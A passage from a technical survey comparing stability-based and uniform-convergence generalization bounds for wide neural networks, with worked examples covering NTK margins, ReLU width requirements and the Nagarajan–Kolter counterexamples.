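The case of exact rank one shows why the theorem works. The matrix passes on a single number s. Because ReLU satisfies σ(cu) = cσ(u) for c ≥ 0, the remaining layers can only multiply |s| by one constant when s is positive and by another when it is negative. To output the labels exactly, the network must give all training examples on the same side of zero the same s. Minimizing the norm keeps |s| away from zero, since a tiny s would need large weights in later layers. The later layers can therefore barely change from one training set to another. Without the rank condition they can change more, and El Harzli and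 colleagues construct a distribution for which the first part of the network is stable but the final output still changes by more than a fixed constant.

The theorem assumes that one part of a network is stable and concludes that the whole network is stable. It also describes a regime far from the NTK. A square Gaussian matrix of width 10,000 has a norm ratio of about 50, and NTK training changes the weights too little to alter that ratio much. El Harzli and colleagues treat minimum-norm networks as an idealization of very long training, which typically moves the weights far from their initial values.

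### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection has its own trainable one-dimensional function, here a weighted sum of fixed spline curves. The 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues that measured NTK margins proves stability bounds for such networks with one hidden layer. Training changes both layers, so the curvature again depends on the distance from w₀. The proof bounds that distance and the sum of the training losses together by induction, much as for deep networks.

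With a margin γ and the logistic loss, the required width is of order log⁶T/γ⁶, up to further logarithmic factors. After a training time of order n, the population loss is of order 1/(γ⁴n), compared with 1/(γ²n) for an ordinary smooth network with one hidden layer. The extra factor of 1/γ² appears because the gap bound contains another factor of the squared distance.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks had larger margins γ than ReLU networks with the same number of weights, but not large enough to offset their bound's dependence on 1/γ⁴ instead of 1/γ². On the XOR-type data, the widest Kolmogorov–Arnold network had a margin of 0.060, so 1/γ⁴ was about 78,000, while 1/γ² for the ReLU network was about 1,200.

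The same paper covers differentially private training, which adds random noise to every gradient so that the trained model reveals little about any one example. The noise has a fixed variance for each weight, so its total size grows with the number of weights, and a network can also be too wide for the theorem. The paper describes a width of logarithmic order as essentially necessary, but its theorem only bounds the loss from above, so it does not prove that wider networks must do worse. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, private test accuracy did peak at a small width of about 8 neurons.

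### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights whose neighbors also have low loss. Each step first moves a distance s uphill along the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, carry the proof for one hidden layer over to this method. Self-bounded curvature and local quasi-convexity work as before, and the required width is still of order g(1/T)⁴, where g(ε) is the distance at which some weights have training loss at most ε. The expected gap is of order

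g(1/T)²/n + 1/T

With an NTK margin and T of order n, this is of order 1/n up to logarithms.

The new condition is that s be at most 1/(ηT²). The method uses only the direction of the first gradient, and when the gradients are small, two runs with nearly equal weights can have different gradient directions. Their uphill points can then be up to 2s farther apart than their weights, which adds a separation of order ηs at every step, regardless of sample size. Over T steps the added separation is of order ηTs, which the condition limits to order 1/T.

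For η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, s can be at most 10⁻⁷. The uphill move then changes the final weights by an amount of order 1/T, so the method is almost identical to ordinary gradient descent. The theorem therefore cannot show any benefit from seeking flat minima. Sun and Lin acknowledge that their bounds do not fully explain the method's practical advantage.

The result for the stochastic version is weaker still. It requires a step size of at most order 1/T, which limits the total training time to a constant. With the logistic loss and the constants in the theorem, the output on any input can change by at most 1/4. A network that starts with zero output can lower its loss from 0.69 to 0.58 at best, so the generalization gap is small mainly because the network has hardly trained.

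### The Gauss–Newton method

Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, proves uniform stability for deep networks with smooth, bounded activations in regression. The method multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the matrix

H_t = α Σ_{s≤t} J_sᵀJ_s + λI

where J_s contains the output gradients for the random batch at step s. Directions in which the output has changed little so far get larger steps. The damping λ keeps H_t invertible.

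Replacing one example now changes both the gradient and the matrix, so the two runs also have different metrics. The proof uses the average of these metrics to track the distance between the runs. It needs two conditions that the theorems for gradient descent on wide networks do not. Each step must project the weights back onto a bounded set, and the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K must stay above a positive constant throughout that set, so the sample cannot contain repeated inputs. Cayci's separate bound on the training loss does not need the condition on K.

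With batches of one example, a fixed λ and constants omitted, the separation after T steps is of order

T/n + √T/m^(1/4) + T/√m

The first term has the same form as the bound for convex losses, and the other two vanish slowly as the network widens. At T = √n, they shrink to the size of the first term only when the width is of order n³, which is roughly 10¹² neurons per layer for 10,000 examples.

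A larger λ makes the method more stable but leaves a training error of order λ that further steps do not remove. Cayci shows that this trade-off eases if the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of the matrices J_sᵀJ_s keeps growing during training. An overparameterized network cannot meet this condition early on, because each example adds at most one direction to the sum. With a million weights and batches of 100, the smallest eigenvalue is zero for at least the first 9,999 steps. In the linearized model it is always zero, because the gradients of n examples span at most n directions, which is fewer than the number of weights.

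## Do uniform convergence bounds do as well in the same regime?

Uniform convergence bounds limit the generalization gap of every network in a class at once, so they cover whichever network gradient descent finds. For several years, the best such bounds for full-batch gradient descent on wide networks fell like 1/√n, while stability bounds fell like 1/n. Newer proofs reach 1/n for ReLU networks and hold with high probability, but they require more neurons.

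### A ball around the initial weights

A proof of this kind first shows that training keeps the weights within some distance r of w₀. It then bounds the largest gap of any network in that ball through the Rademacher complexity,

Rad = E max (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ f(w, xᵢ)

Here the maximum runs over all weights w in the ball, and s₁, …, sₙ are independent random signs. The complexity measures how well the best network in the ball can match these signs on the training inputs. It is 0 for a single network chosen in advance, because the signs cancel on average, and 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of ±1 outputs and no others.

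An exchange of names links this quantity to the gap, as in the replace-one identity. Replace the population loss by the average loss on a second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ. Swapping zᵢ and z′ᵢ changes no expectation but reverses the sign of the i-th difference, so we can attach a random sign to each one:

E max [L(w) − L_S(w)] ≤ E max (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ [ℓ(w; z′ᵢ) − ℓ(w; zᵢ)]

The right side is at most twice the complexity of the losses. The logistic loss changes no faster than the output, so the complexity of the losses is no larger than that of the outputs. The expected gap is therefore at most 2 Rad. For losses between 0 and M, adding 3M√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) to the corresponding bound makes it hold for a single sample with probability at least 1 − δ.

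Stability proofs follow two training runs and use the curvature of the loss between them. Uniform convergence bounds depend only on where the weights end up, so the jump in ReLU's slope causes less trouble. But these bounds take the maximum generalization gap over a set of networks, including some that gradient descent would never find.

### Where 1/√n comes from

In the linearized network, the output is f(w₀, xᵢ) + ⟨φᵢ, w − w₀⟩, and we can find the maximum exactly. The initial output does not depend on w, so its contribution averages to zero. The best w lies at distance r from w₀ in the direction of Σᵢ sᵢφᵢ, which gives

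Rad = (r/n) · E‖Σᵢ sᵢφᵢ‖ ≤ (r/n) · √(Σᵢ ‖φᵢ‖²) ≤ rB₁R/√n

The n features mostly cancel when added with random signs, so their sum has a length of order √n, compared with order n if they all pointed the same way and were added without signs. Dividing the signed sum by n leaves a length of order 1/√n.

On data with NTK margin γ, some weights within distance r = (2C + log T)/γ of w₀ fit the data well. Gradient descent on the linearized network stays within about 2r of w₀, so uniform convergence bounds the expected gap by about 4B₁Rr/√n. For γ = 0.1, B₁ = R = C = 1 and T = n = 10⁷, r is 181 and this bound is 0.23, compared with 0.08 from the stability theorem for softplus networks. At T = n = 10⁹, the uniform convergence bound is 0.029 and the stability bound is 0.0012.

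### True labels and random labels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, obtained the label-dependent bound mentioned earlier. It corresponds to setting r to √(yᵀK⁻¹y), the distance at which the linearized network fits all labels, and gives a population loss of order

√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n)

Suppose the labels follow a function that the linearized network can represent, so that yᵢ = ⟨φᵢ, β⟩ for a fixed vector β. The minimum-norm solution then has norm at most ‖β‖, so yᵀK⁻¹y is at most ‖β‖² for every n. With ‖β‖ = 10 and 10,000 examples, the bound is at most 0.1. For random labels of ±1, yᵀK⁻¹y is typically of order n or more, so the bound does not fall as n grows.

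The proof works only if the network follows the kernel solution closely. *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the width required by such analyses as order n⁶/λ⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. For n = 10,000 examples and λ = 1, that is 10²⁴ neurons. The eigenvalue also tends to zero as the sample grows, because a large sample contains nearly identical inputs.

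Classification with a margin asks for less. When K is invertible, the weights that fit the labels exactly also separate the classes, and dividing their displacement by its length shows that

γ ≥ 1/√(yᵀK⁻¹y)

Up to logarithmic factors, the linearized bound of order 1/(γ√n) is therefore never worse than the bound with yᵀK⁻¹y. It also remains useful when K is singular.

### Training on each example once

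An analysis of stochastic gradient descent can avoid the complexity calculation if the algorithm uses each example only once. The current weights then do not depend on the next example, so the loss on it is an unbiased estimate of the population loss.

Cao and Gu used this fact for deep ReLU networks in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They compared the trained network with the best function in a class they called neural tangent random features, which contains the linearized networks within a given distance of the initialization. Their result also recovers a bound of the form √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n).

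On separable data, Cao and Gu need on the order of 1/ε² examples to reach a test error of ε, so the error again falls as 1/√n. The width must be on the order of 1/ε¹⁴, which is n⁷ in terms of the number of examples. The result in their other 2019 paper, on full-batch gradient descent, requires the same power of 1/ε in the width but on the order of 1/ε⁴ examples, so the error falls only as n^(−1/4).

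### Logarithmic width for shallow ReLU networks

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, removed the powers of n and 1/ε from the width. They consider two-layer ReLU networks, inputs of norm 1 and the logistic loss. Their margin assumption is slightly stronger than the one used so far, because no neuron may contribute more than 1/√m to the length of the separating vector. For a target training loss ε and a failure probability of order δ, define

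r = 4(√(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε))/γ

The theorem requires a width of 4096r²/γ⁶, which is of order 1/γ⁸ up to logarithms.

The proof has to show that no single neuron moves far. Let q_t be the average size of the loss's slope over the training sample at step t. One step moves each neuron's weight vector by at most ηq_t/√m, so a bound on the sum of the q_t is enough. Every step also moves the weights by at least ¾γηq_t along the separating vector. But the weights stay within √2·r of a reference that is itself at most r from w₀, so their total progress along that vector is at most (1 + √2)r. Hence

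η Σ_t q_t ≤ 4r/γ

and each neuron stays within 4r/(γ√m) of its starting point. Earlier proofs had applied the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to this sum, which added a factor of √T and made the width a power of 1/ε.

To bound the complexity, Ji and Telgarsky choose the worst weights for each neuron separately. If every neuron stays within a distance h of its start, it contributes at most h/√(mn), because ReLU is Lipschitz and the rest is the linear calculation again. The m neurons together contribute at most h√(m/n). With h = 4r/(γ√m), the width cancels and the complexity is at most 4r/(γ√n). At the step with the lowest training loss, the probability of misclassifying a new input is then at most

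2ε + 4r/(γ√n) + 6√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

This is of order 1/(γ²√n), with one more factor of 1/γ than the linearized bound. The extra factor arises because limiting each neuron separately allows the weights to move a total distance of 4r/γ, whereas gradient descent moves them by at most about 2.4r. For γ = 0.1, ε = δ = 0.01 and n = 10⁷, r is about 506 and the middle term is 6.4, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. The required width is about 10¹⁵.

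Ji and Telgarsky proved a rate of 1/(γ²n), at the same order of width, for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. The slower rate therefore applied only to training that reuses examples.

### Deep ReLU networks at small width

*How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) extended these results to networks of any depth. It showed that training succeeds even if the linearization error stays at a small constant, whereas earlier proofs for deep networks made it vanish. The result requires some linearized network to fit the data well, but that network may misclassify a small fraction of the training examples.

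Let r now be the distance that each layer of this linearized network may move. Throughout full-batch training, the misclassification probability exceeds twice the training loss by at most the order of the smaller of two expressions:

- 4^D · D² · r√(m/n)
- D^(3/2) · r/√n + D^(11/3) · r^(4/3)/m^(1/6)

The bound also has a sampling term of order √(log(1/δ)/n). When the data have an NTK margin γ, r is of order 1/γ up to logarithms, because the linearized network's weights must move that far to fit the data.

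At small width, only the expression with √(m/n) is useful. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, by Li, Guo and colleagues, the training result of Chen and colleagues needs a width of order D²²/γ⁸. At that width, the term with m^(1/6) is of order 1, and the expression with √(m/n) becomes 4^D · D¹³/(γ⁵√n). Even without the depth factors, this needs more than 10¹⁰ examples to fall below 1 at γ = 0.1. If the width grows to n³D¹³/γ² or more, the expression with the m^(1/6) term improves to order D^(3/2)/(γ√n).

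The result is again better when training uses each example only once. When r is of order 1/γ, Chen and colleagues bound the test error by a term of order D²/(γ²n) plus a multiple of the linearized network's training loss. The width is polynomial in D and logarithmic in n.

### From 1/√n to 1/n

For full-batch gradient descent on separable data, the uniform convergence bound was thus 1/(γ²√n), while the stability bound was 1/(γ²n), which is smaller by a factor of √n. With a million examples, that factor is 1,000. The uniform convergence bound was larger because the standard argument ignores how small the training loss is.

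If a fixed classifier has error probability p, its error rate on n examples fluctuates by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For n = 10,000, the fluctuation is 0.005 at p = 0.5 and 0.0001 at p = 0.0001. Networks that fit well should therefore have smaller gaps than other networks in the ball. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari turned this idea into a uniform bound in *Smoothness, Low Noise and Fast Rates* (2010). Here is an outline of the argument for a nonnegative loss with smoothness constant ρ in the output.

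1. By the self-bounding property, the slope of the loss is at most √(2ρℓ). If we consider only networks with loss at most a, the complexity of their losses is therefore of order √(ρa) · Rad, up to logarithms.
2. Applying this at every loss level gives L(w) ≤ L_S(w) + c√L(w) · Rad for all networks in the ball, with a sampling term of order 1/n and a factor c that contains √ρ and logarithms.
3. Since c√L(w) · Rad is at most L(w)/2 + c²Rad²/2, it follows that L(w) ≤ 2L_S(w) + c²Rad².

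The resulting bound on the gap is roughly √L_S · Rad + Rad². If Rad is r/√n, the last term is of order r²/n. The bound has the same form as the smooth conversion for stability, with Rad in place of Δ. Both use the fact that a smooth loss has a small gradient where its value is small.

The factor log³n in c² is a serious drawback. For the logistic loss with r = 20, the Rad² term is (1/4) · log³n · 400/n if we set the unspecified constant to 1. This is smaller than the ordinary bound of 2r/√n only when n exceeds about 400 million.

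Ji and Telgarsky had already noted that this technique would improve their rate to 1/(γ⁴n), but they did not use it because of the large constants. The γ⁴ comes from squaring their complexity estimate of 1/(γ²√n), so matching the stability rate also required a smaller estimate.

### Neurons that can switch

Lei, Wang and colleagues obtained that estimate by combining two limits on the weights. Both depend on r = 2 log(T)/γ, the distance from w₀ to a reference point with training loss at most 1/T. Up to constants, gradient descent stays within r of this reference point, and each neuron's weights stay within h = r²/√m of their starting values. The second limit holds because each step moves a neuron's weights by at most ηL_S(w_t)/√m, and the terms ηL_S(w_t) add up to order r² over training.

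ReLU is linear on each side of zero. For an input of norm 1, neuron j can switch between active and inactive only if its initial value ⟨w₀ⱼ, x⟩ lies within h of zero. With Gaussian initial weights, the expected fraction of such neurons is at most 0.8h. For r = 20 and m = 10¹⁰, h is 0.004 and the fraction is about 0.3%.

The proof splits the sum over neurons and examples accordingly.

- **Pairs that cannot switch.** The neuron's change in output is exactly linear in its weights. The limit on the total distance applies, and these pairs contribute r/√n to the complexity, as in the linearized network.
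- **Pairs that might switch.** The proof uses the cruder neuron-by-neuron estimate. Because these pairs are rare, they contribute only r²√h/√n, which equals r³/(m^(1/4)√n).

The second contribution is no larger than the first once m ≥ r⁸, so the complexity is of order 1/(γ√n). When ηT = n, the population loss averaged over all training steps is of order 1/(γ²n), the square of the complexity, with probability 1 − δ. For noisy XOR data, the margin γ is of order 1/d, so the rate is d²/n. Ji and Telgarsky point out that this rate matches the lower bound of Wei, Lee and colleagues for predictors built on the fixed kernel.

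This bound is of order 1/n and holds with high probability for a single training sample. The general theorems on uniform stability could not give such a bound because of the sampling term, but here the fluctuations shrink along with the loss.

### Why ReLU needs more neurons

For a smooth activation, the linearization error is of order r²/√m, and keeping it below a constant requires a width m of order r⁴. For ReLU, the error is of order r²/m^(1/4), which requires a width of order r⁸. With r of order 1/γ, these widths are of order γ⁻⁴ and γ⁻⁸.

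Most of this difference comes from the limit on how far a single neuron can move. If the movement were spread evenly, each neuron would move r/√m instead of r²/√m. Up to about r√m neurons could then switch between active and inactive on a given input, and each would add an error of at most r/m to the output. The total error would be at most about r²/√m, as for a smooth activation. A proof that gradient descent spreads its movement this evenly might lower the width required for ReLU to order γ⁻⁴.

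### Switching in deep networks

In a deep network, a neuron can switch because its own weights have moved or because its inputs have changed. Li and colleagues count both kinds of switches in each layer with a threshold κ. About κm neurons start within κ of zero, and the proof treats all of them as switched. Any other neuron has to change its value by more than κ. The squared changes in one layer add up to at most order D⁴r², so at most D⁴r²/κ² further neurons can switch. The two counts balance at

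κ = D^(4/3) · r^(2/3)/m^(1/3)

ignoring logarithms. With three hidden layers, r = 100 and m = 10¹², κ is 0.009, so at most about 1% of the neurons switch, up to constants.

The linearization error is then of order D^(8/3) · r^(4/3)/m^(1/6). For training, this error must be below a constant, which requires a width of order D¹⁶/γ⁸. The generalization proof adds the error directly to the Rademacher complexity, so the error must shrink to 1/√n, which multiplies the required width by n³. The full condition is a width of order n³dD¹⁶/γ⁸. Li and colleagues list only D¹⁶/γ⁸ when they compare their result with others, but that width is enough only for the training result. They leave open whether a logarithmic dependence on n is possible.

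At this width, the population loss averaged over all steps is of order D⁶/(γ²n) with high probability. The dependence on the depth D is polynomial because the proof does not pick up a constant factor at each layer. At initialization, a product of random ReLU layers stretches vectors by at most order D, up to logarithmic factors. The trained network's output therefore differs from its initial output by at most order D²r on the training inputs. To cover every other input, the proof places a fine grid of points on the sphere. The number of points is exponential in D and the input dimension d, but the required width depends on this number only through its logarithm.

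Much of the remaining depth factor seems avoidable. The factor D⁴ comes from bounding the largest loss that any network in the ball can have on any input; the complexity contains no explicit power of D. Li and colleagues use smoothness to bound this loss by order D⁴r². But the logistic loss changes no faster than the output, which gives a bound proportional to D²r. With this bound, their proof appears to give a rate of order (1/γ² + D⁴)/n.

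The complexity does not depend on depth, partly because of the initialization. Neurons in the last hidden layer come in pairs with equal weights and opposite output signs, so at initialization the output is zero, and so is the gradient with respect to every earlier layer. The kernel therefore comes entirely from the last hidden layer, and γ measures how well that layer separates the classes when all earlier layers are random.

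Li and colleagues tested the rate on noisy XOR data with a two-layer ReLU network of only 128 neurons. The test error was about 0.15 · d²/n, both when they varied n at d = 6 and when they varied d at n = 64. The agreement in d²/n is encouraging, but d = 6 allows only 64 different inputs. A random sample of 64 examples contains about 63% of those inputs, so the test error may fall with n partly because the network has seen more of the test inputs during training.

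### The methods compared

The table omits constant and logarithmic factors. "Single pass" means stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. The other results concern full-batch gradient descent. The rates bound the population loss or the misclassification probability on data that the linearized network can fit.

| Source | Method | Activation | Hidden layers | Width | Rate | Guarantee |
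|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Rademacher | ReLU | 1 | n⁶/λ⁴ | √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) | high probability |
| Cao and Gu | single pass | ReLU | any | n⁷ · poly(D) | poly(D)/√n | high probability |
| Ji and Telgarsky | Rademacher | ReLU | 1 | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) | high probability |
| Ji and Telgarsky | single pass | ReLU | 1 | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) | high probability |
| Chen and colleagues | Rademacher | ReLU | any | D²²/γ⁸ | 4^D · D²√m/(γ√n) | high probability |
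| Chen and colleagues | single pass | ReLU | any | poly(D, 1/γ) | D²/(γ²n) | high probability |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | stability | smooth | 1 | 1/γ⁴ | 1/(γ²n) | expectation |
| Taheri and colleagues | stability | smooth | any | 1/γ^(6D+4) | e^(O(D))/(γ²n) | expectation |
| Lei, Wang and colleagues | localized Rademacher | ReLU | 1 | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) | high probability |
| Li and colleagues | localized Rademacher | ReLU | any | n³dD¹⁶/γ⁸ | D⁶/(γ²n) | high probability |

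For shallow networks, stability bounds still require far fewer neurons. At γ = 0.1 and T = n = 10⁷, the explicit width condition is about 2.8 × 10¹¹ for the softplus stability bound and 10²² for the ReLU theorem of Lei, Wang and colleagues. Neither condition is known to be necessary. Ji and Telgarsky show only that, on noisy XOR data, the initial gradients may fail to separate the classes if the width is below about √d/4, which is of order γ^(−1/2).

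Uniform convergence bounds work better for ReLU and for guarantees about a single sample. But the two localized uniform convergence results bound the average loss over all training steps, while the stability theorems apply to the final weights.

In deep networks, the uniform convergence rate has a factor of D⁶ instead of the exponential factor, which was estimated earlier as (D + 1) · 4^D. That estimate exceeds D⁶ from seven hidden layers onwards. The comparison of widths also depends on the sample size. For γ = 0.1, n = 10⁶ and d = 100, the powers in the table favor stability up to six hidden layers and uniform convergence beyond that.

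The localized bounds are weaker than the stability bounds when labels are noisy. Step 3 of the argument doubles the training loss, and comparing gradient descent with a reference multiplies the noise level again. Lei, Wang and colleagues therefore bound the population loss by a constant multiple of L(w*), plus terms that vanish as n grows. The stability results for regression, and those of Taheri and colleagues for noisy classification, show that the population loss approaches L(w*) itself if training stops early enough.

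## Are there cases where one approach works and the other cannot?

Yes, but the known examples do not satisfy the conditions that the NTK theorems assume. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs a problem in which gradient descent generalizes well but every two-sided uniform convergence bound is close to 1. Worst-case stability also fails on this problem. Other learning problems, though not ordinary classification or regression, have a stable solution but no uniform convergence.

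### A classifier with many noise directions

Each input has two parts, x = (2yu, ξ). The first part carries the label y along a fixed vector u of length 1/√n. The second part, ξ, is Gaussian noise in p dimensions with a squared length of about 32, and it is unrelated to the label. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step that raises y·f(x) on every training example. Its weights are then

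w = (2nu, Σᵢ yᵢξᵢ)

The signal contributes 4 to y·f(x) on every input. The contribution of the noise depends on the input:

- **Training example:** the sum contains the example's own noise, which adds ‖ξᵢ‖² ≈ 32, so y·f is about 36.
- **New example:** the noise adds only a random term with a typical size of 32√(n/p).
- **Training example with its noise flipped to −ξᵢ:** the noise subtracts 32, so y·f is about −28.

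For n = 1,000 and p = 1,000,000, the random term has a typical size of 1. The classifier fits the whole training sample and misclassifies only about one new input in 25,000, but it gets every flipped example wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped sample S′ has the same distribution as S. Nagarajan and Kolter use this fact against uniform convergence.

1. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ can ignore a set of samples with total probability δ. It must cover all other samples, and every classifier that training produces on them.
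2. The probability that the bound ignores S or S′ is at most 2δ. For δ ≤ 1/4, it therefore covers both in at least half of all cases.
3. In nearly all of those cases, the classifier trained on S has a tiny population error ε but an error of 1 on S′. The bound must cover this combination, so it is at least 1 − ε.

Shrinking the class of classifiers further doesn't help, because the class already contains only those that training produces, all with low population error. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the same argument applies to bounds that depend on the learned weights.

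### Stability on the same example

The forms of stability in the theorems for wide networks do no better here, although Nagarajan and Kolter suggest algorithmic stability as a promising alternative. If the test point is the i-th training example with its noise flipped, the classifier gets it wrong when example i is in the sample, and almost always gets it right after a fresh example replaces example i. One replacement thus changes the error at this point from 1 to 0, so uniform stability gives a bound of 1.

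Weight distances give an even larger bound. Replacing an example moves the weights by about 8, and the logistic loss has a Lipschitz constant of about 5.7, so the Lipschitz conversion bounds the expected gap by 45, while the true value is about 0.03. The replace-one identity still gives the exact value because it averages over test points, but evaluating it here takes the same calculation as computing the population loss directly.

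Both approaches fail because the weights move too far from their starting point, ending at a distance of 6√n. Rademacher bounds grow with this distance divided by √n, and the classification bound of Taheri and Thrampoulidis grows with the square of that ratio. The ratio is 6 for every n, so more data does not improve either bound.

### A ReLU network on two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter deliberately added noise directions to their linear example, but their network experiment has none. The inputs lie in 1,000 dimensions, with one class spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 neurons by stochastic gradient descent on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples.

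The test error fell roughly like 1/√n. The bad sample is the training set with every point moved straight to the other sphere and its label reversed. It again has the same distribution as the original, and the network misclassified every point in it. Plots show that the decision boundary bends around individual training points, far enough to put the nearest point of the other class on the wrong side. The rest of the argument still applies, but it now relies on measurements of trained networks instead of a proof.

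Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks generally learn a simple boundary with many tiny fluctuations specific to the training sample. The fluctuations hardly affect predictions on new inputs, but they make the class of trained networks look complex.

In ordinary training, the weights also move farther from initialization as the number of training examples, n, grows. For a network of depth five and width 1,024 trained on handwritten digits, this distance grew at least as fast as n^0.4, while the test error fell like n^(−0.43). A bound proportional to the squared distance divided by n would fall no faster than n^(−0.2).

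### Why the ReLU bounds do not conflict

Lei, Wang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, used uniform convergence to prove rates of order 1/(γ²n) for ReLU networks. Their rates describe the case where the margin γ stays fixed as n grows. The weights then need to move only a distance of order log(T)/γ, so the Rademacher complexity of the ball they stay in goes to zero, and two-sided uniform convergence works too. In the linear example, the signal weakens as the sample grows, and the margin on the training sample is only about 6/√n, so R²/(γ²n) is about 0.9 for every n.

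A second difference is that the ReLU proofs bound only how far the population loss can exceed the training loss. The flipped sample has the opposite gap, with an error of 1 on the sample and almost none in the population. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover one-sided bounds, but they argue that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes bounds (which average over a distribution of networks), rely on two-sided bounds.

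Making the ReLU bounds one-sided would not be enough to make them useful in the linear example, because they would still contain a Rademacher complexity that does not shrink. A one-sided bound over only the trained classifiers would be small, because they all have low population error, but using that fact requires already knowing that they generalize.

### Uniform convergence for a nearby predictor

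Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence can fail for the trained predictor ŵ. They apply it to a surrogate Q that depends less on the details of the sample:

E[L(ŵ) − L_S(ŵ)] = E[L(ŵ) − L(Q)] + E[L(Q) − L_S(Q)] + E[L_S(Q) − L_S(ŵ)]

Uniform convergence has to bound only the middle term. A surrogate that depends on less of the sample makes this term smaller but usually fits the training data less well, which increases the last term.

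The main illustration is a classifier on bit strings that misclassifies only the complements of its training inputs, which are formed by flipping every bit. With 1,000 training examples of 100 bits each, its population error is below 10⁻²⁶. But it misclassifies every string in the sample of complements, so uniform convergence fails as before.

The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. It errs on the complement of a given training input with probability about 2^(−k). Averaging over the redrawn bits leaves the expected population loss unchanged, so the first term of the decomposition is zero. The resulting bound on the gap is about 0.014 for k = 20 and 0.00001 for k = 30.

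For Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, the natural surrogate sets the noise weights to zero. Its population and training errors are both zero, so there is almost nothing left to bound with uniform convergence. The difficult part is the decomposition's first term, the error that the noise weights add on new inputs, which needs a separate calculation. Nagarajan and Kolter anticipated this surrogate and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes. The decomposition answers this objection only when something other than uniform convergence bounds the difference between the two predictors.

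Negrea and colleagues defend letting the problem change with n in these examples. Practitioners also train larger models when they have more data, so a theory of such models should cover sequences of increasingly complex problems.

### Problems that only a stable rule can learn

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, give a convex problem in which even minimizing the training loss fails. The model is a vector h of length at most 1. Each example consists of a target vector x and a string α of bits, and its loss is the length of h − x after deleting the coordinates where α is 0:

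ℓ(h; x, α) = √(Σⱼ αⱼ(hⱼ − xⱼ)²)

Suppose that x is always zero and the bits are fair coin flips. With n examples and more than 2ⁿ coordinates, the probability is above 0.63 that some coordinate j has the bit 0 in every example. The vector with a 1 in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere then has training loss 0 but population loss 1/2, while the best vector, h = 0, has population loss 0. So if the number of coordinates stays above 2ⁿ as n grows, the gap does not shrink for all vectors at once.

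Adding a penalty (κ/2)‖h‖² to the training loss solves the problem because it makes the minimizer stable, as in ridge regression. With κ of order 1/√n, the excess risk is of order 1/√n for every distribution and any number of coordinates. Limiting the length of h in advance would not work, because the best vector is 0 for some distributions and has length 1 for others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that a learning problem is solvable if and only if some stable rule nearly minimizes the training loss.

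This separation does not apply to linearized networks. When the loss depends on h only through an inner product ⟨h, φ(x)⟩, with bounded weights and features, uniform convergence holds in any number of dimensions. More generally, a classification or regression problem is learnable for all distributions only if uniform convergence holds. Nagarajan and Kolter's example is consistent with this because it concerns one algorithm on one distribution for each n, while learnability requires success on every distribution.

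### True labels and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues raised a similar objection to stability in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), pointing out that uniform stability does not depend on the labels. Hardt and Recht repeat it in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) and conclude that uniform stability cannot explain why large deep models generalize.

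If an algorithm can fit any labels, then on coin-flip labels its training error is 0 and its population error is 1/2, so its generalization gap is 1/2. Uniform stability bounds this gap in the worst case over all datasets, so its value must be at least 1/2. That value is the same when the labels are correct, even if the actual gap is tiny.

Gradient descent can satisfy a useful uniform bound only if it stops before it fits random labels. In the earlier convex example with a bound of 0.2, the expected logistic training loss on random labels cannot fall below log 2 − 0.2 ≈ 0.49.

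The on-average bounds for wide networks avoid the objection because they take expectations over the actual distribution, including its labels. The classification bound is 2.7/n times the sum of the expected training losses. If a network fits correct labels with an average training loss of 0.01 over n steps, this bound is 0.027. With random labels, the population loss is at least log 2 whatever the network learns. If training ends with a loss of 0.02, the gap is at least 0.67, and the theorem implies that the training loss averaged at least 0.25 over the n steps. Wide networks that satisfy the theorem's conditions can therefore fit random labels only slowly. Zhang and colleagues had observed slower training on random labels, and Arora and colleagues explained it for wide two-layer ReLU networks by how fast training proceeds along different kernel directions.

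Gradient descent also has to travel farther from initialization to fit random labels. Random labels limit the NTK margin to about B₁R/√n, so the distance to a good fit grows at least like √n. In the softplus example with n = 10⁷, the theorem bounds the gap by 0.08 for data with a margin of 0.1, but the same formula gives at least 7,900 for random labels. The regression bound is also larger for random labels, because it depends on yᵀK⁻¹y. The same is true of uniform convergence bounds that depend on the distance from initialization, so this sensitivity to labels is not unique to stability.

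### Interpolation without stability

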